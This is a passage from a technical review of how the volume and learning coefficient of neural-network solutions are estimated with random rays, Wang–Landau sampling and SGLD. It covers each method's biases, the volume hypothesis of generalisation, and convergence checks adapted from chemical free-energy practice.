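Dividing by |v| corrects for the uneven choice of directions, and P has determinant 1 so that it leaves volumes unchanged. Using P to choose directions is called preconditioning. For a quadratic bowl, the ideal P is proportional to H^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian. This P turns the ellipsoid into a ball, so a single ray is again enough.

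The full Hessian is too large to compute for a big network. But Adam, a popular optimiser, already keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight, and Scherlis and Belrose use this as a rough estimate of the Hessian's diagonal. If we know each curvature of the bowl with spread-out curvatures to within a typical factor of two, the error of a typical ray falls from 3,148 nats to about 120. But the remaining error is proportional to d, so with a million weights it would be about 120,000 nats.

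They first tested a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,810 weights, using 3,000 rays for each choice of P. Because overestimates are very unlikely, the choice that gives the largest estimate is the most accurate. Adam's squared gradients did about as well as the Hessian's exact diagonal, and both did much better than plain rays. Surprisingly, the full Hessian hardly helped. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the flattest directions at w* may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region.

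### Volumes of trained networks

Huang and colleagues used rays to compare the volumes of the basins around good solutions and deliberately bad ones. They produced the bad ones by "poisoning" the training, adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, the normal network classified 97.1% of test images correctly and the poisoned network 28.2%, though both fitted the training data perfectly. Using 3,000 rays per network, they estimated that the basins around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

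A small difference in shape can produce a gap like that. With 270,000 weights, making a basin 9% wider in every direction increases its volume by about 10,000 orders of magnitude.

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison on ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, using 1,000 rays and a KL cutoff of 0.01 nats on held-out images. The poisoned network again had the smaller volume at the end of training, with or without preconditioning. For much of training, its volume was larger than the normal network's, probably because the poison slowed its learning. It became smaller after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

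One plain ray for the normal network was so long that it determined the estimate and nearly reached the range of the preconditioned rays. A different set of random directions could therefore have changed the gap considerably. The preconditioned comparison is better evidence, but it may still partly reflect a difference in the spread of curvatures.

The largest network tested was Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that randomly drawn weights have about a 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) chance of producing a model within 0.01 nats of KL divergence from it. The volume shrank throughout training, quickly at first and then smoothly.

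That probability corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 or 32 bits computers usually use to store one. Some of the excess could be real, because trained weights may lie far out in the tail of the initial Gaussian, where the probability is low. Some of it probably comes from underestimating the volume, but the size of that error is unknown.

### The slope with respect to the cutoff

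Since V(ε) ≈ cε^λ, we can try to estimate λ by measuring the volume at several cutoffs and finding the slope of log V(ε) against log ε. For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose found a slope of d/2, where d is the number of weights. ConvNeXt had a similar slope for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². A regular model has λ = d/2, which is the maximum possible, while published LLC estimates for neural networks are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the KL divergence may be less singular than the training loss, or that the Gaussian weighting may raise the slope by cutting off the flat directions.

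A simpler explanation is that the estimator itself produces this slope. Nearly every random direction has some component along a steep axis, so for small steps the loss along the ray grows as r². The ray's length is then proportional to √ε, so r^d is proportional to ε^(d/2) however many flat directions the network has.

Consider a bowl with 500 directions of curvature 0.01 and 500 exactly flat ones, so that λ is 250. The table gives minus the log of the Gaussian-weighted volume, with γ = 1 and the Gaussian centred on w*:

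| Cutoff ε | Exact | Typical ray |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1,883 | 3,763 |
| 0.005 | 1,308 | 2,612 |
| Slope | 250 | 500 |

The slope of 500 can't come from the Gaussian, because the exact column includes the Gaussian too. Stretching the rays doesn't change the slope either, because the loss along each stretched ray is still quadratic. So a measured slope of d/2 isn't evidence that a network is regular.

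### Does volume explain generalisation?

Much of the interest in these measurements comes from the volume hypothesis. It holds that networks generalise well mainly because solutions that generalise occupy more of weight space, so training is more likely to find them. Its strongest form is that training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks and prefer a weaker version. The log odds of training ending in region A rather than region B are the sum of the log ratio of the regions' volumes and the log ratio of the average densities with which training samples them. The weaker hypothesis is that the volume term is larger for suitable regions with low training loss.

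Poisoned networks fit this pattern, but a large volume doesn't guarantee good generalisation. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on 60 MNIST images and on all 60,000, then measured the volume of each network's basin using the loss on the 60 images. The networks trained on all 60,000 had much smaller volumes but much better test accuracy, about 98% compared with 67%.

This is still compatible with the volume hypothesis. With 60 images, training finds the large basin because it is large. Adding correct data raises the loss there, leaving a smaller low-loss region that generalises better. When each network was measured on its own training set, ten times as much data shortened the longest ray by about a third.

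Fan and colleagues also tracked networks learning modular arithmetic. These networks can fit the training data long before they generalise, which is known as grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the low-loss volume shrank.

The researchers used 500 rays per network, which takes about 50,000 passes through the dataset. Because the estimates almost always rise with more rays, they interpret only the estimates' relative sizes. In two tasks, including the arithmetic task, the estimates varied as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes.

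### Counting weights at every level of error

Rays measure the region around a single network. Wang–Landau sampling, which physicists introduced in 2001, counts all the settings of the weights that have a given error. It is easiest to explain for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Let g(E) be the number of settings that make E errors on the training set. The algorithm estimates g as follows:

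1. Start with g(E) = 1 for every E, an update factor f = e, and an empty tally of visits.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new error E′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(E)/g(E′)).
4. Multiply g at the current error level by f and add one to its tally. Do this even after a rejection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all levels have similar tallies. Then clear the tallies, replace f with its square root, and continue until f is almost 1.

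If g were exact, the walk would spend equal time at every level, because the acceptance rule would give rarer levels proportionally larger weight. When g is too low at some level, the walk visits that level more often, and each visit raises g there. These corrections get smaller during the run because the factor f shrinks.

The result determines g only up to a constant factor. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) fix the constant in *Density of states in neural networks* by covering every error level, since the counts must add up to 2^d for d binary weights. One run then gives the free energy at every temperature, because Z(β) is proportional to Σ g(E)e^(−βE).

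For a one-layer network that separates two classes, the largest number of weight settings had 50% error. The curve is symmetric because reversing the sign of every weight reverses every answer. With random inputs it is Gaussian, but with MNIST zeros and ones it falls almost linearly on either side of the peak, so the structure of the data affects how rare good solutions are.

*Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (Yang, Arora and Bachmann, 2025) studies a nine-parameter network with continuous weights. The network learns exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Simple random sampling was enough for a network this small, and Wang–Landau sampling combined with a related method confirmed the results. The density of states peaks at losses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which correspond to getting between zero and all four of the input cases wrong. Losses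 in between are rare, which helps explain why training can stall on plateaus. With more hidden neurons, the smaller peaks disappear.

### Random networks and trained networks

To test the volume hypothesis, we need to count weight settings by test accuracy as well as training error. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) did this for small networks and found that the most common states had much higher test accuracy than those reached by typical training. It proposed switching to molecular dynamics, which uses the gradient of the loss to move through weight space more efficiently.

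Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used Wang–Landau versions of Monte Carlo and molecular dynamics on networks with 116 to more than a million parameters. At low training loss, the most common networks generally did better on test data than networks trained by SGD or similar methods. They call this the high-entropy advantage, where entropy means the logarithm of the volume. The advantage was larger in narrow networks.

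Later work found the same advantage in modular arithmetic. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks sampled for high entropy kept about 95% test accuracy after memorising noisy data, while networks trained with a variant of Adam dropped to about 75%. This result can still be consistent with the shrinking volumes that Fan and colleagues measured during grokking, because rays measure only one neighbourhood. The density of states covers all networks with the same accuracy, and many small regions can together have more volume than a few large ones.

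Other experiments had given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, and the resulting networks generalised worse than ones trained by SGD. This method is feasible only for tiny datasets, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement.

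They tested this on three binary networks, with 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights, and trained each on 30, 300 or 600 images. Several walkers covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes exchanged networks. For each case, Pakman and colleagues found the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors, which is what random sampling would almost always give. These are the results for the smallest network, compared with gradient descent on the full training set:

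| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Gradient descent's lead shrank with more data in most cases. One exception was the deeper network on MNIST, where the lead fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6. With 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points in every case.

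Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more data depends on how we measure it. On MNIST, the randomly sampled networks in the table made 1.7 times as many test errors as the trained ones with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. For the two larger networks, the ratio was also higher at 600 images than at 30 on MNIST, and lower on Fashion-MNIST. The results support the idea that the typical solution improves with more data, but it is clearly catching up with gradient descent only on Fashion-MNIST.

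These runs don't give an absolute volume for any network. To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only the six highest levels of training accuracy and a window of test accuracy about ten points wide, so they can't use the total of 2^d configurations to set the normalizing constant. The longest run still took 645 hours, because every proposed change required evaluating the network again on the training set and 10,000 test images.

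## Errors from the sampler in large networks

Every temperature-based estimate is an average over samples from the tempered posterior. In a large network, these samples come from SGLD, which takes finite steps, follows minibatch gradients and has no accept-reject test to correct its errors. It therefore samples from a slightly different distribution than intended. Finite steps and gradient noise bias the complexity estimate upward, at least on a quadratic loss, and short chains bias it downward. A chain that leaves the basin can bias the estimate in either direction.

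### Finite steps

Take one direction with loss ½κw² and use the full gradient. The SGLD update is then

w ← (1 − ηh/2)·w + √η·ξ, where h = nβκ + γ.

The intended distribution has variance 1/h. The chain instead settles at the variance s² that a step leaves unchanged:

s² = (1 − ηh/2)²·s² + η, so s² = (1/h) · 1/(1 − a), where a = ηh/4.

The LLC estimate is nβ times the average loss ½κs². If the tether is weak, h is almost equal to nβκ, and

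λ̂ = 1/(2(1 − a)).

The correct value is 0.5, but the estimate is 0.526 at a = 0.05 and 1 at a = 0.5. Once a reaches 1, every step overshoots the minimum and lands at least as far away on the other side, so the chain diverges.

If every direction has the same curvature, the relative error doesn't depend on the number of directions. For the thousand-dimensional bowl, a = 0.05 raises the estimate from 499 to 526. Thermodynamic integration uses the same average at each temperature, so a = 0.05 throughout raises F from 4,605 to 4,847. The variance estimator squares the factor, which gives 0.554 per direction.

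The Leimkuhler–Matthews method removes this error on a quadratic. It replaces the noise in each step with the average of that step's noise and the next step's, which makes the variance exactly 1/h at any stable step size. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) extends the method to stochastic gradients, but averaging the injected noise does not reduce the noise in the gradients.

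### Gradient noise

A minibatch gradient is the full gradient plus a random error, and this error spreads the weights further. If a single example's gradient has variance c and the batch contains B examples, each step adds (η²/4)(nβ)²c/B to the variance, on top of the intended η. For a model that matches the data distribution, c equals the curvature κ at the best weights. The estimate for one direction becomes

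λ̂ = ½ · (1 + a·nβ/B) / (1 − a).

With a million examples, β = 1/log n and batches of 500, nβ/B is 145. At a = 0.05, the estimate is then 4.3 instead of 0.5, and gradient noise causes nearly all of the error. Reducing the error to 5% requires a step size about 145 times smaller.

Gradient noise adds no more error than the finite step size does if nβ is at most the batch size B. Researchers often use an nβ well below n/log n, which makes this condition easier to meet but loosens the loss tolerance. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), for example, uses nβ = 1,000, which is below the 4,800 game levels it evaluates per step.

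*Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) detects the error by checking whether the chain looks statistically the same when played backwards. A chain in equilibrium does, but minibatch noise breaks this symmetry and drives SGLD to a biased steady state. Larger batches reduced both the asymmetry and the bias. Cai's correction for noisy loss evaluations does not help, because it changes the measured losses but not the weights that the chain visits.

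### Chains too short for the flat directions

A chain normally starts at w*, so its variance starts at zero and takes about 1/(ηh) steps to approach its final value. Until then, the estimate is too low. Flat directions have a small h, so they need many steps, but the steepest direction limits the step size η for every direction.

The bowl with curvatures from 10⁻⁸ to 1 shows how this combines with the step-size error. Its estimate with perfect sampling is 304, using a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1. The table gives the average SGLD estimate after a given number of steps with full gradients, where a refers to the steepest direction:

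| Steps | a = 0.05 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 161 | 240 | 299 |
| 10,000 | 223 | 296 | 351 |
| 100,000 | 279 | 322 | 366 |

The estimate of 299 is almost right only because an error of −67 from the short chain nearly cancels an error of +62 from the large steps.

At a = 0.05, each tenfold increase in steps adds about 60 to the estimate. This drift is hard to see because the estimate rises by only about 3 between steps 9,000 and 10,000, while single samples scatter by about 14. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can mean the LLC is seriously underestimated. Cullen and colleagues note that, at the extreme, a tiny step size can freeze the chain and give an LLC near zero.

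A short chain also acts as a tether. In T steps of size η, noise alone spreads the chain by √(ηT) along a flat direction, as far as a tether of strength 1/(ηT) would allow. Lau and colleagues measured ResNet-18, an image classifier, with γ = 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and chains of up to 3,000 steps. At 3,000 steps, 1/(ηT) is about 1,700, so the length of the chain determined the size of the neighbourhood and γ had little effect. Networks can still be compared if η and T stay the same, but doubling the number of steps halves the effective tether strength.

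### Leaving the basin

If the chain finds a region of lower loss, the estimate falls and can become negative. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the sampler training the model, and finds that it happens with a weak tether, a high nβ and a small step size.

The same study describes an escape in the opposite direction, to worse policies. The study replaces the loss with regret, the amount by which a policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. Many bad policies have similar regret, so they form a large plateau. With a weak tether, a low nβ and a large step size, the chain can drift onto this plateau and stay there. The estimate is then roughly nβ times the regret of a generic policy, regardless of the landscape near w*. Cross-entropy is less prone to this because it is unbounded and remains informative at high loss.

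To avoid both problems, the study uses a tether strength of 200, with five chains of 6,000 steps and a step size of 10⁻⁶. At these settings, an exactly flat direction reaches about 70% of its equilibrium variance by the end of the run. Each chain takes about an hour on one GPU, so each checkpoint takes about five GPU hours.

### Why the convergence guarantees fail

Langevin motion in continuous time has the right distribution under mild conditions, but proofs for finite steps need much stronger ones. *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026), for example, relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change, and a contraction constant, which makes chains with different starting points draw together. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) gives shrinking steps as the remedy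 for step-size bias, but even the standard proofs for shrinking steps restrict how fast the gradient can grow.

Deep linear networks break these conditions because their loss has degree 2M in the weights, where M is the number of layers. Each entry of the product of M weight matrices has degree M, and the loss squares the error. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the highest-degree terms do not cancel, except for datasets that occur with probability zero. The gradient is therefore linear in the weights with one layer and cubic with two.

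A single weight with loss w⁴/4 shows what goes wrong. Ignoring the tether, the update is

w ← w·(1 − (ηnβ/2)·w²) + √η·ξ.

If |w| exceeds 2/√(ηnβ), the factor in brackets is below −1. The step then lands on the other side of the minimum, further away than it started, and the next step overshoots by even more. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the chain will eventually cross this threshold at any fixed step size.

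The chain can take a very long time to blow up, though. With nβ = 72,382, the weight is typically about 0.06 from the minimum. At η = 0.01 the threshold is 0.07, and the chain blows up almost at once. At η = 0.0001 the threshold is 0.74, which no run of practical length would reach. A given estimate may therefore be right despite the missing guarantee, but there is no general bound on its error. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem, and think the answer depends on which region a finite chain effectively explores.

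### Tests on deep linear networks

Since theory does not settle the question, researchers test samplers on deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients are known. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated random architectures with random weights, and lowered the rank of about half the layers. They then ran SGLD with batches of 500 and kept the last 10% of each chain. Lau and colleagues report the same experiments:

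| Approximate number of weights | Step size | Steps | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates closely matched the exact values at every size. There are fewer runs for the largest networks, partly because computing time was limited and partly because some chains diverged, and the counts do not show how many runs were lost to each cause. If many chains diverged, the remaining runs may come from the easier networks.

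The two studies also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses the full gradient and an accept-reject test. The test network had two hidden layers of twenty ReLU neurons. With 100 to 100,000 examples, the samplers gave almost the same LLC, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The true network generated the labels without noise, so at the true weights every example has zero gradient and minibatches add no gradient noise. With 100,000 examples and the same batch size of 32, nβ/B would be 271, and if the labels were noisy, gradient noise could have dominated the estimate. Both samplers also started at the same weights and used the same step size, so chains too short to explore the flat directions could have affected both equally.

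Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on 100 random networks in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. They tested plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size for each weight (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that give the weights momentum. Every estimate came from one chain of 50,000 steps. Estimates for the largest class took roughly four minutes each on an H100 GPU.

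Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but for plain SGLD a significant fraction of the estimates diverged at that step size. The study plots the error and failure rates but does not tabulate them, and its comparison of average error and spread includes only settings at which fewer than 10% of the estimates failed. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between networks, and more often ranked networks in the right order, though their advantage was less clear in the smallest class.

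The bowl with spread-out curvatures suggests why a good step size always exists. Small steps make the estimate too low and large steps make it too high, so some step size in between must give the right answer. With 10,000 steps, this happens when a is about 0.6 in the steepest direction, which is close to the limit of 1. A chain with steps this large can easily diverge on a network that isn't exactly quadratic. Researchers can find the right step size when they already know the answer, but they don't know the answer for a transformer.

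### A separate step size for each weight

RMSPropSGLD keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step size by √v. It scales the injected noise to match, so in the ideal case the target distribution stays the same. This is a form of preconditioning, like stretching the rays in a volume estimate.

For a well-fitted model, minibatch noise makes v roughly proportional to the curvature κ. Dividing by √v then halves the spread in curvatures on a logarithmic scale. With a = 0.05 in the steepest direction, the slowest direction in the bowl with curvatures from 10⁻⁸ to 1 relaxes in about 670 steps instead of 362,000. After 10,000 steps, the estimate would be about 306 with preconditioning and 223 without it. The figure of 306 excludes error from gradient noise.

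The gain is this large only if the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights, because a separate step size for each weight cannot isolate a steep direction that mixes many weights. Step sizes that depend on the current weights also need a correction term to preserve the target distribution exactly, and the version Hitchcock and Hoogland tested omits this term.

Preconditioning also handles rescaled ReLU neurons. Furman and Lau rescaled a layer over eight orders of magnitude and got the same LLC each time. But they set the preconditioner by hand from the known scaling factor, so the experiment does not show that an adaptive sampler would find the right preconditioner.

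When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD fails visibly. The loss spikes, and the estimate can be orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible value. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces look normal. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore prefer RMSPropSGLD for networks where the correct value is unknown.

### From linear networks to transformers

Accurate estimates on deep linear networks with 100 million weights show that size alone does not make the sampler fail. These networks also have large flat regions, because inserting an invertible matrix between two layers and cancelling it with its inverse leaves the output unchanged. An estimator that assumed a quadratic bowl with no flat directions would return d/2, which is wrong for these networks.

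A transformer could still be much harder to sample. The tests begin at, or train towards, weights that reproduce the true function exactly, whereas a language model never matches its data distribution exactly and may not be at a minimum. The tests on linear networks use inputs from −10 to 10, which make the curved directions steep and probably easier for a short chain to explore. A transformer may have many directions that are nearly but not exactly flat, which short chains miss. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that linear networks are only one class of degenerate model. Furman and Lau say that accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain unknown until mathematicians can calculate more exact values.

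The ranking results may not carry over either. The benchmark networks have very different widths, depths and ranks, so their learning coefficients should differ widely. Ordering them is easier than detecting a change of a few percent between two checkpoints of one transformer.

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one test on a four-layer attention-only transformer, measuring a single attention head through training at four step sizes. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves than plain SGLD and fewer spikes in the loss. There was no exact answer to compare against, so these results show that the estimate is stable but not that it is correct.

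### What chemists check

Chemists have the same problem, and they have written down what to check before reporting a free energy. *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* (2020) covers simulations that turn one molecule into another through unphysical intermediate states. Its main checks are:

- **Equilibration.** Discard the start of the run, up to a time t₀ chosen to leave as many uncorrelated samples as possible. The whole run should be at least about 20 times as long as t₀.
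- **Decorrelation.** Estimate how many steps separate two effectively independent samples, and keep only samples that far apart. BAR and MBAR need at least about 50.
- **Agreement over time.** Compute the free energy from the first half of the run and again from the second half. A difference above 1 k_BT, or one unit of F, indicates poor convergence.
- **Agreement between methods.** Apply several estimators to the same samples. They should agree to within about 1 kcal/mol, or 1.7 units of F.
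- **Repeats.** Run the simulation again with new random seeds and slightly different starting configurations.

For intermediate states, chemists also compute an overlap matrix, whose entries give the probability that a sample from one state could have come from another. *Alchemical Free Energy Estimators and Molecular Dynamics Engines* uses a minimum overlap of 0.03 between neighbouring states. All but one of its calculations met this minimum when averaged over repeats, but more fell below it in individual repeats.

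Researchers use such checks in practice. *Improving ABFE Calculations for GPCRs by Addressing Errors in Apo-State Representation* requires the two halves of a run to agree within 0.5 kcal/mol and takes its error bars from independent repeats. *Open-channel structure of a pentameric ligand-gated ion channel* allows the halves to differ by about 1 kcal/mol and also compares forward and backward exponential averages at each stage. *Comparative Analysis of Relative Ligand Binding Free Energy Simulation Methods* checks the overlap matrix and the agreement between forward and reverse estimates.

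LLC estimates often get less scrutiny. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) chooses its sampler settings mainly from plots of the loss, and takes 200 draws per chain. The deep linear network tests discard 90% of each chain, so the whole run is only 1.1 times as long as the discarded part, compared with a factor of 20 in chemistry.

Discarding so much can also hide the drift that comparing the two halves of a run should reveal. For the bowl with spread-out curvatures, a run of 10,000 steps at a = 0.05 averages 177 in its first half and 214 in its second, a clear sign of drift. If we keep only the last 1,000 steps, the averages of their two halves differ by less than 2, but the estimate is still about 80 too low.

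### Checks that a large network can afford

Chemistry's tolerance of one unit of F is too strict for most work on network complexity, where the tolerance should depend on the difference that the researcher wants to detect. Several of the checks themselves are affordable, given that one LLC run is:

| Check | Main error it reveals | Approximate extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare early and late parts of the run | Short chains | None |
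| Repeat with new seeds | Simulation noise | One run per repeat |
| Halve the step size and double the steps | Finite steps and gradient noise | Two runs |
| Start a second chain from a hotter distribution | Short chains | One or two runs |
| Run gradient descent from the last sample | Escape to another basin | A short training run |
| Require overlap between temperatures | Gaps in BAR or MBAR | Up to thousands of runs |
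| Accept or reject every step | Finite steps and gradient noise | Thousands of times the original run |

Both errors are nearly proportional to the step size, so they can be mostly removed by halving it and extrapolating to zero. For the original bowl with full gradients, the estimate is 525.6 at a = 0.05 and 512.1 at a = 0.025. A straight line through these gives 498.6 at a = 0, and the correct value at this tether is 499.3. The chain with the smaller step size needs twice as many steps to explore as far as the other.

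Repeats with new seeds are less informative than they seem if every chain starts at w*, because they all underestimate the flat directions by the same amount and give nearly the same wrong number. Wang, Jiang and Ryde (2025) describe a similar problem for molecules in *Impact of Varying Velocities and Solvation Boxes on Alchemical Free-Energy Simulations*. A single simulation tends to stay near its starting point and understate the uncertainty, so they vary both the surrounding water molecules and the initial velocities between repeats.

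For a network, it helps to run a second chain that approaches equilibrium from the other side. A chain from w* starts with too little spread, so the second chain starts from a hotter distribution, which has too much. In the bowl with spread-out curvatures, we can draw the hot start from the tether. After 10,000 steps at a = 0.05, the chain from w* gives 223 and the hot chain gives about 1,180. After 100,000 steps they give 279 and 353, and after a million both give 305. In a real network, a start that is too hot may lie in another basin, so a moderately higher temperature is safer.

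Collecting 50 uncorrelated samples in the slowest direction of this bowl would take about 36 million steps of plain SGLD, but only about 67,000 with ideal preconditioning. When λ is large, fewer than 50 samples are enough to estimate the mean loss precisely. But a chain too short to produce 50 uncorrelated samples in the slow directions is probably also too short to remove the bias.

Overlap matters only for methods such as BAR and MBAR, which need too many temperatures to be practical for large networks anyway.

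An accept-reject test at every step is impractical because it needs the loss and gradient on all the data. With a million examples and batches of 500, that means about 2,000 times as much computation per step, and the steps must also be smaller. Chemists also generally run ordinary molecular dynamics without such a test, and the best-practice guide introduces it for swaps between simulations at neighbouring states.

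Lau and colleagues suggest computing the acceptance probability on about one step in twenty as a diagnostic, without rejecting any steps, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Low acceptance means that the steps are too large, so their printed advice to increase the step size when acceptance is too low is backwards. Their formula also assumes twice the drift and twice the noise variance of their SGLD update, so ε in the formula should be half the SGLD step size.

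This target is stricter than an LLC estimate needs. For a bowl with equal curvatures, an acceptance of 0.9 corresponds to a = 0.025 with a thousand directions and a = 0.0005 with 100 million. Small errors in every direction add up in the acceptance probability, but they cause the same relative error in the LLC however many directions there are. Tuning to 0.9 with 100 million directions therefore makes the steps about 46 times smaller than a 2.6% step-size error would allow, so the chain needs about 46 times as many steps to explore the flat directions.

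## Comparing checkpoints, models and components

Most interpretability studies only need to show whether the estimated learning coefficient rises during training, or which of two networks has the higher estimate, so they don't need the true value. Lau and colleagues, for example, have no exact values for image classifiers, so they change one training choice at a time and compare the estimates. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses the same sampler settings at every checkpoint of a language model. This relies on the paper's stated hypothesis that the choice of temperature doesn't distort comparisons between checkpoints.

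Both rely on shared errors cancelling between two estimates. For this to work, the two runs must use the same data, β, γ, step size and chain length. The two networks must also have similar curvatures, and the error must not depend on how far training has gone. Researchers control the settings, but not the curvatures or how the error changes during training.

### Which errors cancel

If two estimates are too high or too low by the same amount, the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An error that multiplies both by the same factor leaves their order and ratio unchanged. Estimates for attention heads at a single checkpoint can share an additive error if they all use the same measured reference loss. When minibatch noise makes that loss too high, every estimate falls by the same amount.

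Finite steps multiply the estimate by a factor that depends on curvature, so two checkpoints sampled with the same step size can have different errors. For the thousand-dimensional bowl at a = 0.05, SGLD with full gradients gave 526 instead of 499. If training makes the bowl four times as steep, the same step size gives a = 0.2 and an estimate of 625, although λ is still 500. Lau and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their deep linear networks. Acceptance probabilities varied between networks that shared a step size, with a tail of low values that may indicate poor estimates.

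Errors in the estimates also change during training. The bowl's estimate was 137 when the tether was centred 1 away from the minimum, compared with 499 when it was centred at the minimum. A network that is still settling can therefore seem to become much more complex even if the landscape doesn't change. In Cai's MNIST runs, the choice of reference loss determined whether the curve rose or fell.

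The ranking tests on deep linear networks don't show whether errors cancel between neighbouring checkpoints, which differ far less than those networks do.

### Two networks that swap places

Identical settings and perfect sampling still don't guarantee the right order. Suppose networks A and B each have 1,000 weights. A has 600 directions with curvature 0.0001, B has 400 with curvature 0.01, and all the other directions are exactly flat. The true λ is 300 for A and 200 for B. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the quadratic formula ½ Σ nβκ/(γ + nβκ) gives these estimates:

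| Tether strength γ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 296 | 200 |
| 1 | 264 | 200 |
| 10 | 126 | 197 |
| 100 | 20 | 176 |

The networks' complexity ranking reverses at γ = 3.7, which is within the range of 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues recommend. Two researchers who both choose γ from that range could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which network is more complex.

Only the ratio γ/(nβ) matters in the formula, so changing the temperature has the same effect. With γ = 1 and nβ = 1,000, the estimates are 27 for A and 182 for B.

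The exact free energy at β = 1 and γ = 1 also ranks B above A, at 1,842 to 1,385. A constrains more directions, but B constrains its directions much more tightly, so which one counts as more complex depends on the loss tolerance. Repeating the estimates at several values of γ, as for a single network, would show whether the ranking holds.

### How chemists compute differences

Chemists often want to know which of two similar drug molecules, A or B, binds more tightly to a protein. If they compute each binding free energy separately and subtract, the errors can be larger than the difference, because each calculation has to cover a molecule leaving the water and entering the protein.

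Instead, they gradually turn A into B inside the protein, changing the few atoms that differ, and then do the same in water. No such transformation happens in nature, but free energy depends only on the end states, so any path between them is valid. The two transformations and the two binding processes form a closed cycle, around which the changes add up to zero. Therefore

ΔF_bind(B) − ΔF_bind(A) = ΔF_protein(A→B) − ΔF_water(A→B).

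This is safer than relying on errors to cancel, because the calculation leaves out the large contributions that A and B share. The distributions along the path also overlap well, so bridge sampling needs few intermediate states.

Cycles also provide a check on the computed changes. With three molecules, the changes for A→B, B→C and C→A should add up to zero, so a large remainder reveals poor sampling. A small remainder is weaker evidence that the changes are correct, because an error that depends only on the molecule, not on the path, cancels around the cycle.

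LLC comparisons have no such check. Researchers estimate each network's LLC separately, so the differences around a cycle of three networks always add up to zero, however wrong the estimates are.

### Paths between networks

Two checkpoints of one network have the same weights at different values, so we can connect them by moving the tether. Let its centre w_s go from w_A to w_B as s goes from 0 to 1, while the loss, β and γ stay the same. The general formula for thermodynamic integration gives

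F_B − F_A = −γ ∫₀¹ E_s[w − w_s] · (w_B − w_A) ds.

The average measures how far the samples are from the tether's centre. In effect, we pull the network through weight space on a spring and record the force. The formula contains no reference loss, and the loss affects the result only through the gradients the sampler uses.

In a quadratic bowl, the standard deviation of one sample of this force is at most √γ times the distance between the checkpoints. With γ = 1, a distance of 10 and 1,000 independent samples, the standard error is at most about 0.3 nats. In the thousand-dimensional bowl, computing F separately with about as many samples for each checkpoint would give a standard error of about 8 nats for the difference in F.

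The main difficulty is equilibration, because a straight line between distant checkpoints may cross a region of high loss, where samples lag behind the tether or fall into another basin. The path could instead pass through checkpoints saved between the two, since the free energy difference doesn't depend on the path. Running the path in both directions would reveal some of the lag.

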